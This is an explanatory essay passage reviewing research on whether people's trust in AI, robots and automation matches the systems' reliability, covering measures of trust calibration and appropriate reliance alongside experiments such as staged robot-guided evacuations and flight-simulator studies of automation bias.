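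The experiments were also often artificial. Participants spent about 35 minutes on average with the system, and in 12 studies they had nothing at stake, although most researchers agree that trust requires some vulnerability. One team staged an emergency evacuation that its participants rated 1.5 out of 7 for credibility.

Some researchers prefer to record what people do because they consider behaviour more objective than a questionnaire. Of the 25 papers in the review that did so, 18 counted how often participants followed the system's recommendations. But like a questionnaire, this count doesn't show whether the participants were right to follow them. Following 80 per cent of a program's recommendations is sensible if nearly all of them are correct, but foolish if half of them are wrong and the participant could have noticed. Only 4 papers broke their measures of behaviour down by whether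 the system was right, even though in most of these experiments the researchers would have known which recommendations were correct.

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, searched for experiments that tried to match trust to what a system could do. They found over 1,000 papers and kept 96. They discarded duplicates, theses, purely theoretical papers and qualitative studies, so these counts don't show how many studies ignore reliability. But they also excluded studies with the same gap as the X-ray example, which compared trust with and without an explanation but had no information about the system's ability. Without that information, nobody could judge whether the increase in trust was appropriate.

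Only two of the 96 papers came from medicine. Wischnewski and colleagues had come across other health studies, but many of them tried to increase trust regardless of what the system could do. In research on self-driving cars, by contrast, many studies tried to reduce trust that the cars did not deserve. Wischnewski and colleagues suggest that health researchers may assume that patients and doctors trust automation too little. That assumption may be correct, but measuring people's trust alone cannot confirm it, because it also depends on how trustworthy the programs are.

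The largest of the reviews, by Benk and colleagues, covers 1,156 empirical articles on trust in AI from 2000 to 2023. The corresponding author worked in a rich Western country in 80.5 per cent of them. The review calls most of this research exploratory and finds that the rapid spread of AI into new applications has hindered in-depth study of trust. About a quarter of the articles cite Lee and See, who set out the idea of calibration, though a study can compare trust with reliability without citing them.

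Some researchers have addressed the problem. Two of the ten most cited articles in the same review are about how a model's accuracy affects trust and how to calibrate trust in AI advice. But *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI and ethics, concludes that researchers still do not know how to compare trust with trustworthiness in practice. They lack concrete measures of a system's trustworthiness and of how well people's perceptions match it.

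### From "this raises trust" to "do this"

Readers can easily take a finding about trust as advice. A paper's introduction says that trust is essential for people to adopt self-driving cars, and its experiment shows that people trust a car more when it seems more human. A designer who reads both will conclude that cars should seem more human, even if the researchers never recommend it.

A real study resembles this example. Benk and colleagues' list of the most cited articles includes a 2014 driving-simulator study by Waytz and colleagues, whose title says that anthropomorphism, or giving a machine human features, increases trust in an autonomous vehicle. This could be true of both a safe car and a dangerous one, so it gives designers a reason to make a car more humanlike only if drivers trust the car less than they should. If drivers already expect a lane-keeping system to stop for stationary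 cars, a more humanlike car would strengthen that dangerous belief.

Wischnewski and colleagues call trust unwarranted when it comes from features that have no effect on reliability, such as a human-like appearance or a good reputation. Including reputation among these features seems too harsh, since a company that has sold dependable machines for years will usually have a better reputation than one that has not.

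Everett and colleagues observe that computer scientists try to build AI that people will trust, so that more people will adopt it. But irrelevant features such as attractiveness can mislead people, so the qualities that lead people to trust an AI may not be the ones that should. For example, many researchers want AI systems to explain themselves because hidden reasoning is risky, but the evidence that explanations increase trust is mixed.

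Lower trust counts against an explanation only if explanations are judged by how much trust they produce. If an explanation lets a doctor see that a program has mistaken a scratch on the film for a fracture, she should trust that result less. A team that measured only trust would record this as a failure and might remove the explanation from the next version. Everett and colleagues ask whether society should aim for trust in AI at all. They argue that researchers should study how people think about AI and also consider what kind of world trust in it helps to create.

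### In defence of measuring trust

It is still reasonable to study trust for its own sake. Political scientists ask people which party they intend to vote for without judging whether that party deserves to win, and psychologists can study attitudes to machines in the same way. If parents refuse a safe medical program because it sounds cold, that is worth knowing, and researchers can find it out by talking to the parents.

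Measures of trust also help predict what people will do, or at least what they intend to do. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested the most widely used trust questionnaire, a 12-item scale published by Jian and colleagues in 2000. In the first study, 270 people in the US read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that helped choose a phone plan, or a medical diagnosis app. Half read that the system performed well, and half that it performed badly.

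People who read about the better system trusted it much more, by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations. Trust also predicted whether they intended to follow the system's recommendations. More than 70 per cent of the variation in their intentions was accounted for by trust together with age, sex, education, general readiness to trust, and which version they had read. Once trust was included, none of the other factors added anything significant. A second study, which varied how fairly the system treated its users, also found large differences in trust.

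This is good evidence that the questionnaire scores change with what people believe about a system. It is weaker evidence about what they would do with a real one, since nobody used any of these systems. People also stated their trust and their intentions one after the other, in answer to fairly similar questions, which probably made the two agree more closely than trust and behaviour would in daily life. Those who said they generally trusted machines gave higher scores, at least to the systems that performed well, so a mean of 5.2 partly reflects who was in the sample as well as how they judged the machine.

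Researchers who study calibration also need trust questionnaires, because they can't compare trust with reliability until they have measured trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that asking people about their trust can give an inaccurate measure, because they may misjudge how trustworthy the system is. This confuses inaccurate measurement with misplaced trust. A questionnaire can accurately record misplaced trust, and studies of overtrust depend on this.

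The most practical defence of measuring trust alone is that reliability is often unknown. Establishing a low failure rate can take hundreds of trials, and a chatbot may change before the trials are over. The systems in the studies by McGrath and colleagues existed only as descriptions, so they had no reliability to measure. A rule that researchers must never measure trust without also measuring reliability would prevent most research on how people react to new machines. It would be more reasonable to ask researchers to record the task, the conditions and the system version, so that others can compare trust with reliability later. Until then, they should avoid calling the trust they found too high or too low.

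### Which claims need the machine's reliability?

The defence covers claims about people's attitudes, but not claims about whether those attitudes are correct, nor most advice about what to do. The table applies this distinction to the doctors and their X-ray program.

| Claim | What the researchers need to know besides trust |
|---|---|
| Doctors trust the program more when it gives explanations | Nothing |
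| Doctors who trust the program more intend to use it more | What the doctors intend |
| Doctors who trust the program more use it more | How often each doctor uses it |
| Doctors trust the program too much, or too little | How reliable it is at the same task, in the same conditions |
| Explanations bring trust closer to what the program deserves | Its reliability, and a common scale for trust and reliability |
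| The hospital should add the explanations | Its reliability, how good the doctors are without it, and how much harm mistakes do |

If researchers know only that one program is better than another, they can check whether doctors trust the better one more. But as Wischnewski and colleagues point out, doctors who do may still overtrust both programs.

Researchers can sometimes show that trust is mistaken without knowing how reliable the machine is. Suppose a team randomly assigns doctors to two versions of a program that differ only in whether the voice reading out the results is warm or flat. The doctors who hear the warm voice report mean trust of 6.0, and the others 5.2. The program is equally reliable for both groups, and they use it for the same task, so if the scores reflect what the doctors expect of it, at least one group must be wrong. The flat voice may make doctors undervalue an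 excellent program, or both groups may trust a bad one too much, and the team cannot tell which. But it has shown that something other than reliability affects the doctors' trust, so that trust is not fully warranted.

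## How can a study measure trust against reliability?

An experiment that changes only a program's voice can show that something besides reliability affects people's trust. To find out whether trust also changes with reliability, researchers have to vary the reliability and keep the voice the same.

### Varying the machine's reliability

Suppose a team has a set of X-rays and knows which ones show fractures. It can build two versions of a program that look identical, one set to read 95 per cent of the X-rays correctly and the other 60 per cent. The team then randomly assigns each doctor to one version, lets them work with it for a while and measures their trust. If the doctors with the better version trust it more, by a margin too large to be chance, then reliability has affected their trust, because nothing else about the program differs.

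Most of the studies in the 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed varied the system's capabilities, and only a few held them fixed or measured them. Chen and colleagues gave participants systems that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. De Visser and colleagues let each participant use a system whose reliability fell from 100 per cent to 67, then 50, then 0. Helldin and colleagues made it snow in a driving simulator, which made the automated car less reliable. Unlike the studies that set percentages, the snow study tests whether drivers notice that conditions have changed what the car can do.

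Some people trust machines more readily than others, so a study can control for this by testing the same people at every level of reliability. But people who watch a system get worse may guess what the experiment is about. Pop and colleagues combined this approach with a comparison between groups. One group's system fell from 100 per cent reliability to 80, another's rose from 60 to 80, and a third's stayed at 80. All three groups finished with equally reliable systems, so a difference in their final trust would have to come from what they had seen earlier.

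Participants also need enough evidence to form a sensible view. A system that is right 80 per cent of the time has about one chance in five of getting at least 18 of its first 20 cases right. Someone who saw this could reasonably conclude that the system is right 90 per cent of the time. Researchers should therefore record what each participant saw, and compare the participant's trust with that record as well as with the system's true reliability. Otherwise they may mistake a participant's bad luck for poor judgement.

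### The causal test of warranted trust

Varying reliability is also the way to test whether trust is warranted. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls trust in an AI model warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes that trust. Trustworthiness here always means the ability to keep some "contract", such as making correct predictions or not discriminating by race. A person's trust is therefore warranted if changing the model's ability to keep the contract would change the trust.

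The definition refers to causes because trust can match reliability without depending on it. A company with a large budget may build both a good model and a polished interface. If users trust whatever looks polished, they will tend to trust the better models more, and researchers who survey many products will find that trust matches reliability fairly well. But if the company replaced its model with a worse one and kept the interface, users would trust it just as much. Their trust was unwarranted from the start, even though the original model was reliable.

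Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust in a model, changing the model's actual trustworthiness, and then measuring trust again. Researchers might handicap the model or replace it with one that is always right. The size of the change in trust indicates how far the trust was warranted.

It makes sense to vary the interface in the same experiment. Suppose the X-ray team gives doctors both versions of its program, each with either a plain or a polished interface, and asks how many of the next 100 X-rays they expect the program to read correctly. The (invented) average answers are as follows.

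| | Plain interface | Polished interface |
|---|---|---|
| Program right 95 per cent of the time | 80 | 88 |
| Program right 60 per cent of the time | 62 | 70 |

Making the program 35 points more reliable raises the doctors' expectations by 18 points, and polishing the interface raises them by 8. Their trust is partly warranted, and the experiment shows roughly how much reliability and the interface each contribute to it.

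Warranted trust may still be badly calibrated. The doctors with the plain interface expect about the right amount from the worse program, but 15 points too little from the better one. As worded, Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust requires only that trust change when trustworthiness does, so a doctor who trusted the program more as it got worse would meet it. They presumably did not intend this, and researchers should check that trust changes in the right direction.

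The test also has to give people a chance to find out that the model has changed. If the team secretly handicaps the program and asks about trust five minutes later, nobody's trust will have changed, however sensible they are. How long people need depends on where their trust comes from. Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic when people can follow the model's reasoning and it matches their idea of good reasoning. They call it extrinsic when it rests on the model's results, which people may know from use, from published tests or from an expert's opinion. A patient may trust a program because the hospital's experts tested it. Her trust depends on the program's reliability, but it will change only when the experts test the program again and tell her the result, so a one-hour experiment would wrongly class it as unwarranted.

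Participants also need something to lose, since Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust requires perceived risk. They looked at the seven sets of tasks in ERASER, a benchmark for programs that explain how they interpret text, and judged that only two or three were suitable for studying trust. In the others, people could easily do the task themselves or would suffer no harm from a wrong answer. They used the length of the text as a crude measure of effort, but their point is a good one. In one of the suitable sets, the task is to determine what a medical trial found. Many experimenters pay participants for correct answers, which creates some risk, though much less than a doctor faces.

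### Asking for a success rate

The X-ray team asked doctors for a number out of 100 so that it could subtract that number from the program's success rate. A score from 1 to 7 would not allow this, because a 6 has no set equivalent in X-rays read correctly. The same 6 could count as overtrust or undertrust, depending on how a researcher converted it.

The most common solution, according to Wischnewski and colleagues, is to compare average trust in more and less reliable systems. This avoids any conversion but shows only whether people trust the more reliable systems more. Other researchers calculate the correlation between trust and reliability, which is not much better. Someone who expects systems to be right 70, 71 and 72 per cent of the time, when they are actually right 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the time, has a perfect correlation even though she barely distinguishes them. Merritt and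 colleagues measured how much trust changes when reliability does, which they called trust sensitivity. They warned that more sensitivity is not always better, because very sensitive people may overreact.

If a study asks people for an expected success rate, researchers can subtract the actual rate from it. A doctor who expects 85 correct readings out of 100 from a program that gets 95 right undertrusts it by 10 points. If she also gives her expectations for other versions, the researchers can measure how finely she distinguishes between them, which is her resolution. They should report the average size of doctors' errors as well as the average expectation. If half the doctors expect 100 per cent from an 80 per cent system and the other half expect 60, the average expectation is right even though every doctor is wrong by 20 points.

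The question must describe the same task and conditions as the reliability figure. Asking separately about missed fractures and false alarms may also help, since a doctor could estimate the total number of errors correctly but misjudge how many there are of each kind.

Trust includes a willingness to be vulnerable as well as a belief about how often the machine will succeed, and the same information can affect the two differently. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke on an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. Telling people about the system brought their confidence in it closer to its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Asking only for expected success rates would have missed the second result, so a trust questionnaire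 is worth keeping alongside that question. The standard 12-item scale has seven items about trust and five about distrust, and the results of Scharowski and colleagues support scoring them separately.

### Scoring decisions case by case

What people say about a system is also an imperfect guide to what they will do with it, so researchers have to record decisions to learn about reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they would rely more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.425. Their answers accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice.

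Looking at individual decisions can also reveal skill that an average hides. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time at a yes-or-no task, no better than chance. An explanation then shows users which kinds of case the model is more likely to get right. A credit-scoring model, for example, might do well with one group of applicants and badly with another. Users then know when to follow the model, even though its accuracy has not changed.

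In the usual procedure, a person gives an answer, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the first answer to define two measures:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

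Both measures run from 0 to 1, and someone who always ended up with the better of the two answers would score 1 on each. Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start do not count, because they do not show whether the advice made a difference.

Suppose a doctor judges whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture. There are only two possible answers, so if she and the program are both wrong, they have given the same answer. Assume she never changes her mind when the program agrees with her.

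| First answers | Number of X-rays | What the doctor does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program right, doctor right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Program right, doctor wrong | 20 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
| Program wrong, doctor right | 10 | Keeps her answer in 4 | 4 |
| Program wrong, doctor wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. She is right in 79 cases, compared with 70 if she had worked alone and 80 for the program. If she had chosen the right answer every time they disagreed, she would have been right in 90. Her final answer agrees with the program's in 91 cases: the 60 where both were right, the 15 where she rightly switched, the 6 where she wrongly switched, and the 10 where both were wrong. A researcher who counted only agreement might conclude that she makes very full use of the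 program, and would miss how often she switched wrongly or failed to switch when she should have.

The two relative measures also show whether the doctor can tell good advice from bad. If she switched in a random 70 per cent of disagreements, she would score about 0.70 for relative AI reliance and 0.30 for relative self-reliance. Whatever the percentage, the scores of someone who cannot tell the difference should add up to about 1. The doctor switches in 75 per cent of the cases where the program is right and 60 per cent of those where it is wrong. Her scores are therefore 0.75 and 0.40, which add up to 1.15, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much.

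When a study reports only one of the measures, a general readiness to switch can look like an improvement. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only pointed out features of the case, but relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. The estimates are rough (the fall in self-reliance could be anything from 1 to about 25 per cent), and the two results use different comparison groups, but the pattern looks more like extra switching than better judgement.

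A single overall rate of appropriate reliance has the same fault. When an AI is usually right, people can raise the rate just by following it more, as the doctor would gain a point by following her program every time. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

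Relative measures need a lot of data because they use only the disagreements. If the doctor's X-rays are independent, her score of 4 out of 10 for relative self-reliance is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. Someone who works through 20 cases may never be right when the AI is wrong, and would then have no score for relative self-reliance. Researchers can pool data from many participants to describe a group, but they should be slow to label any one participant as over-reliant.

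### Relying too often, or in the wrong cases?

It is hard to say whether this doctor relies on the program too much or too little. She did worse than the program, so she would have done better to follow it more. But in 6 of her 11 avoidable mistakes, she changed a right answer to a wrong one, which most researchers would call over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that published studies contain the same contradiction. They resolve it by separating how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

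They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. The doctor follows the program in 21 of 30, so hers is 0.70. They then compare her score, *B* = 79, with three others:

- The **rational baseline**, *R*₀, is the better of always following the AI and always following the person's first answer. Here it is 80.
- The **rational benchmark**, *R*, is the best average score that anyone could get by choosing between the two answers after seeing the case. Here it is at most 90.
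- The **mis-reliant benchmark**, *R*ₘ, is the best score for someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as the doctor does. Such a person would follow it in the 20 disagreements where it is right and 1 where it is wrong, and score 89.

The difference between the benchmark and the baseline, 10 decisions, is the most that the doctor and the program can gain by working together. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

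Reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ)/(*R* − *R*₀) = (90 − 89)/10 = 0.1

Discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*)/(*R* − *R*₀) = (89 − 79)/10 = 1.0

So only 1 of her 11 avoidable mistakes comes from following the program too often, and the other 10 come from following it in the wrong cases. Advising her to trust the program a little less would achieve almost nothing unless the advice also helped her see which answers to reject.

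The framework measures losses in points scored, so it ignores errors that do no harm. If a doctor and a program were both guessing, her reliance loss would be zero however often she followed the program. Researchers can also give a missed fracture more weight than a false alarm.

The weak point is the benchmark of 90, which assumes that something in each X-ray shows whether the doctor or the program is right. Suppose instead that all 30 disagreements look alike. The program is right in 20 of them, so the best policy is to follow it every time and score 80. The appropriate reliance level is then 100 per cent, and the doctor's 70 per cent is too low. Against the benchmark of 90, the appropriate level was 67 per cent and hers was slightly too high. Whether she over-relies or under-relies therefore depends on how much she could learn from the X-rays about which of them is right.

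Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating an upper and a lower bound for the benchmark. For the upper bound, they assume a rational person could have known the results in the data from the details of each case. For the lower bound, they group similar cases and see whether the person or the AI did better in each group. They check the groups on data they had set aside, because results in very small groups could be due to chance. If both bounds lead to the same conclusion, the uncertainty matters little.

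Reanalysing three well-known experiments with the framework changed their interpretation. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was consistently better at it than they were. Even a perfectly rational person would have gained very little by combining the two judgements, so the experiment could hardly show people and AI doing better together than either alone. The reanalysis also showed why telling people the AI's accuracy helped more than highlighting words in the review. Reliance loss was similar in both conditions, but people told the accuracy were better at choosing when to follow the AI.

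Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. The people did better than either they or the AI would have done alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. In the original paper, Bansal and colleagues suggested that explanations had not helped because people over-relied on the AI. People did follow it too often, but nearly all of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions.

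Asking people for a first answer, which the case-by-case measures require, may change the reliance that researchers want to measure. In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction straight away, and others made their own first. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups, but Guo and colleagues found that those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Similarly, a doctor who normally sees the program's verdict beside the X-ray could behave differently in a study that makes her give her own first. Researchers could check for this effect by including a group that sees the advice immediately.

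Guo and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. The framework requires people to choose between their own answer and the AI's, so it does not suit estimates such as a house price, where they can settle on a figure in between. A high discrimination loss also does not show whether people misjudge the AI or themselves. A doctor who does not know which fractures she tends to miss may need information about her own record more than about the program's.

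### The lack of an agreed measure

Researchers have not settled on any of these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis, narrowed 729 search results to 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions. It excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching, and found three views of what appropriate reliance is.

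Ten of the studies took the "traditional" view, which measures only whether people's final decisions follow right advice and reject wrong advice. When a task has two possible answers, this is the same as measuring whether the final decision is right. Another ten used the relative measures from Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two took the "dominance" view, developed by Cabitza and colleagues, which measures whether the AI's influence on people's decisions is beneficial or harmful.

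The views differ most when the person and the AI both start out wrong. On the traditional view, the doctor over-relied in all 10 of these cases, because her final answer matched wrong advice. The relative measures leave these cases out, because she would have been wrong without the program too. That seems fairer to her, but it ignores any harm the program did by confirming her mistakes and making her less likely to recheck them.

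Even measures with the same name can differ. Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance as following wrong advice, but their formula counts only the cases where people change a right answer to a wrong one, and divides that count by the number of disagreements. The table applies both versions, and several other common measures, to the same 100 X-rays.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
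| Agreement with the program | 91/100 | 91% |
| Final accuracy | 79/100 | 79% |
| Switching, among disagreements | 21/30 | 70% |
| Final accuracy, among disagreements | 19/30 | 63% |
| Over-reliance, as a share of wrong advice | 16/20 | 80% |
| Over-reliance, as a share of disagreements | 6/30 | 20% |
| Under-reliance, as a share of right advice | 5/80 | 6% |
| Under-reliance, as a share of disagreements | 5/30 | 17% |

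Two papers using different formulas could report over-reliance rates of 80 per cent and 20 per cent for the same decisions by the doctor. Comparing over-reliance across papers is therefore risky unless they use the same formula.

The review also found that 13 of the studies measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. A study that omits under-reliance tends to favour anything that makes people more suspicious, because it counts how often they reject wrong advice but not how often they reject correct advice. Of the 22 studies, 20 tested lay people or crowd workers, who do short tasks online for pay, so their results may not hold for doctors using a program they know well.

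### What a study should report

Researchers do not have to agree on a measure before they can make their studies comparable. They mostly need to publish enough for readers to calculate the measure they prefer. For a task with clear right and wrong answers, such as reading X-rays, a study should report at least:

- the task, the conditions, the system version and what a mistake costs the participants
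- how reliable the system was, how the researchers set or measured this, and what participants saw or heard about it
- how accurate the participants were without the system
- the success rate that participants expected, if the study makes claims about overtrust or undertrust, along with any trust score
- how many decisions fell into each combination of first answer, AI advice and final answer, each marked right or wrong

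The last item is only eight numbers. A reader can use them to calculate every figure in the table above and both relative measures, and to see whether people followed the system more when it was right than when it was wrong.

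## Does people's trust follow the reliability of machines?

People's trust follows the reliability of machines to some extent. In most experiments where researchers controlled how well the machine worked, people said they trusted it less after seeing it fail. Trust followed reliability best when the errors were obvious and involved the task people next wanted the machine to do. It followed poorly when people were busy or could not check the machine's work. In those conditions, people were also more easily swayed by irrelevant features, such as the length of an answer. People's behavior often changed less than the trust they reported.

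*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) cites a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues of 11 papers on trust in robots. The robot's performance was more strongly associated with trust than any other factor. But the correlation was only 0.34, so performance accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Trust questionnaires are imprecise, so the true figure may well be higher, but other factors clearly matter too.

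### Following a robot that has failed

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on overtrust. All 26 volunteers followed a robot during what looked like a fire, although half had already seen it guide them badly. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room. The faulty version went to the wrong room and circled before finding the right one, as in the story that Chita-Tegmark and colleagues asked people to imagine. After the volunteer had gone in and the door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back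 of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

The team then tried other failures on 16 more people. An experimenter told some of them that the robot had broken down, and during the emergency the robot pointed others to a dark room blocked by furniture. Most people in the dark-room test still did not leave the way they had come in. R&D World reports that of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, 2 waited with it and 3 used the marked exit.

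The main result is less decisive than it sounds, because only 13 people saw the robot fail before the alarm. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that all 13 would follow it. Everyone followed the robot whether or not it had failed, so we also cannot tell from their behaviour whether the failure lowered their trust. They may have trusted it less but still enough to follow it.

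Following the robot may also not have been a mistake. The robot in the main experiment pointed to a real exit, and someone might reasonably think that a robot built for emergencies would be better at finding exits than conference rooms. Still, both tasks require knowing the way around the building, so the earlier failure was relevant. The people who followed the robot towards the dark room are a much clearer case of overtrust. The researchers plausibly suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure, but they did not test this.

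Robinette and colleagues ran two online experiments that had quite different results. They asked people to find their way out of a virtual maze twice, each time with the option of using a robot guide. In the first experiment, 106 people could earn a one-dollar bonus, which began to shrink after 30 seconds. Some had a robot that went straight to the exit, while others had one that wandered for 90 seconds or stopped in the wrong place.

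Among people who used a bad robot in the first round, the share who said they trusted it fell by 53 percentage points, to 40 per cent. Yet 70 per cent of this group chose it again, compared with 83 per cent of those who had used the good robot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 42 people who stayed with a bad robot, 15 mentioned curiosity when asked why, so their choice was a poor measure of their trust.

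In the second experiment, the researchers told 129 other people to act as they would in a real emergency, and said they would "survive" only if they got out within 60 seconds. Trust in the bad robots again fell by 53 points, but this time about half the people who had used one refused to use it again.

People in a real building followed a robot that had failed, while half of those who imagined an emergency in an on-screen maze did not. The smoke and the robot's physical presence may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that people in the maze had seen the robot fail to find an exit, the same task they needed it for next, whereas people in the building had only seen it fail to find a room.

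A later experiment, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), suggests that the willingness to follow was not a fluke. Researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning the 112 subjects, and about 95 per cent followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. But the experiment compared individuals with groups, and one approach to designing the robot with another, so it does not show whether people would have followed a worse robot less often.

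In the second well-known robot experiment, *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) compared a home robot that worked properly with one that made errors. Each of the 40 participants came to a friend's house for lunch, but the friend was out and the friend's robot met them. The faulty robot sometimes moved in the wrong direction and carried out the participant's choices incorrectly. The robot then asked the participant to throw away unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop, using a password it gave them.

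People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but complied with its requests about as often as people with the good robot did. Compliance depended more on the kind of request, particularly on whether people could undo its effects.

Trust appeared to follow reliability when measured by questionnaire, but not when measured by compliance. The participants' comments help explain the difference. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* reports that 26 of the 40 described just following instructions, and 8 mentioned that they were in an experiment. Many seem to have been obeying the robot rather than trusting it. The robot's faults also had limited bearing on some of the requests. Smooth driving, for example, is hardly evidence that a friend wants his post thrown away, so people with the robot without faults had little more reason to comply.

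### Is it right to stage danger?

Testing whether people would trust a robot with their lives is ethically difficult, because trust requires risk and an ethics board is unlikely to let researchers put participants in real danger. According to Salem and colleagues, telling participants they are about to meet an unsafe robot would also be unacceptable, because of the stress. Even if the risk were real, participants might feel safe because they knew a university had approved the study. If so, someone who follows a faulty robot may be placing well-founded trust in the university, which the researchers will record as too much trust in the robot.

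Deception partly solves this problem. The Georgia Tech volunteers did not know what the study was about, and the subjects in the 2023 experiment did not expect an alarm. But people who believe a building is on fire may panic or fall on the stairs, and these participants did not agree to be frightened. A participant who learns the alarm was staged might also be slower to leave when she later hears a real one.

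Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, gives the best reason for accepting some of these drawbacks. People in an emergency are often tense, confused and likely to react to a robot without considering how well it performs. Laboratory results may therefore be a bad guide to what they will do, and relying on them could endanger the people the robots are supposed to save. The contrast between the maze and the smoky corridor supports him. A staged alarm seems justifiable if it will help people decide whether to install such robots and a virtual maze could not answer the question, but much less justifiable if the only aim is to learn something interesting about trust.

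Some questions can be studied outside the laboratory at little risk. Robohub describes 72 trials by Serena Booth in which a small robot, in some cases apparently delivering cookies, asked people to let it into a student residence. People who felt threatened by the robot were as likely to help it enter as those who did not. Booth did not vary the robot's reliability, but her result is another reason not to infer people's attitudes from their behavior.

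### Automated aids and busy people

Psychologists found similar behaviour in simulated cockpits long before they tested it with robots. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students did a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Students who used it missed events that it failed to point out, and did worse at monitoring than students who had no computer. Some also followed its wrong recommendations, even though these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

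Aroyo and colleagues describe automation bias as thinking that a technology is more capable than it is, and distinguish it from complacency, in which people stop watching a system that still needs watching. It is hard to tell from an error alone which of the two caused it. A student who misses a fault may believe that the computer never fails, or may know that it sometimes fails but be looking at something else.

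In an earlier flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, an automated system monitored the engines. People who also had to steer and manage fuel often missed the system's failures, particularly when its reliability stayed constant, but people whose only task was to watch the system caught nearly all of them. Missing some failures can be reasonable when checking takes attention away from flying. People have less excuse for following a recommendation that contradicts a reliable instrument in front of them.

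People's trust in an automated car can recover quickly after a failure. In a driving-simulator experiment with 31 people, half experienced a malfunction in which the car warned them, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. By the next measurement, after the car had overtaken another vehicle without trouble, their trust was back at 5.7. At the end of the main drive, they trusted the car about as much as those who had seen no malfunction. In a second experiment, with 47 people, trust fell and recovered in the same way among drivers who had not learned beforehand what might cause a malfunction.

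Whether drivers' trust recovered too quickly depends on what they were trusting the car to do. A car that malfunctions once in 23 miles is much less dependable than one that does not. But the malfunction showed that the car could stop safely when something went wrong, and that is a good reason to trust it with one's safety. The trust questions covered the system as a whole, so they cannot show whether drivers learned to trust the car to stop safely but not to keep going. The first experiment also had only about 15 people in each group, so it could have missed a lasting difference in trust.

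### Can people lose too much trust?

A visible error can also lower trust too far. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes two apparently opposite findings from earlier research. People sometimes trust computers too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and sometimes too much, which they call algorithm appreciation.

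The evidence for algorithm aversion comes largely from experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015. People could earn money by choosing between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and make mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. Logg, Minson and Moore, by contrast, found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm.

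The two findings are compatible if people start out expecting a lot from machines and then react strongly to errors. Something like this happened in the first maze experiment, where 85 per cent of people chose a robot they knew nothing about. Jones and colleagues also found that people relied heavily on AI advisers at first, and relied on them less only after evidence that the advisers were wrong.

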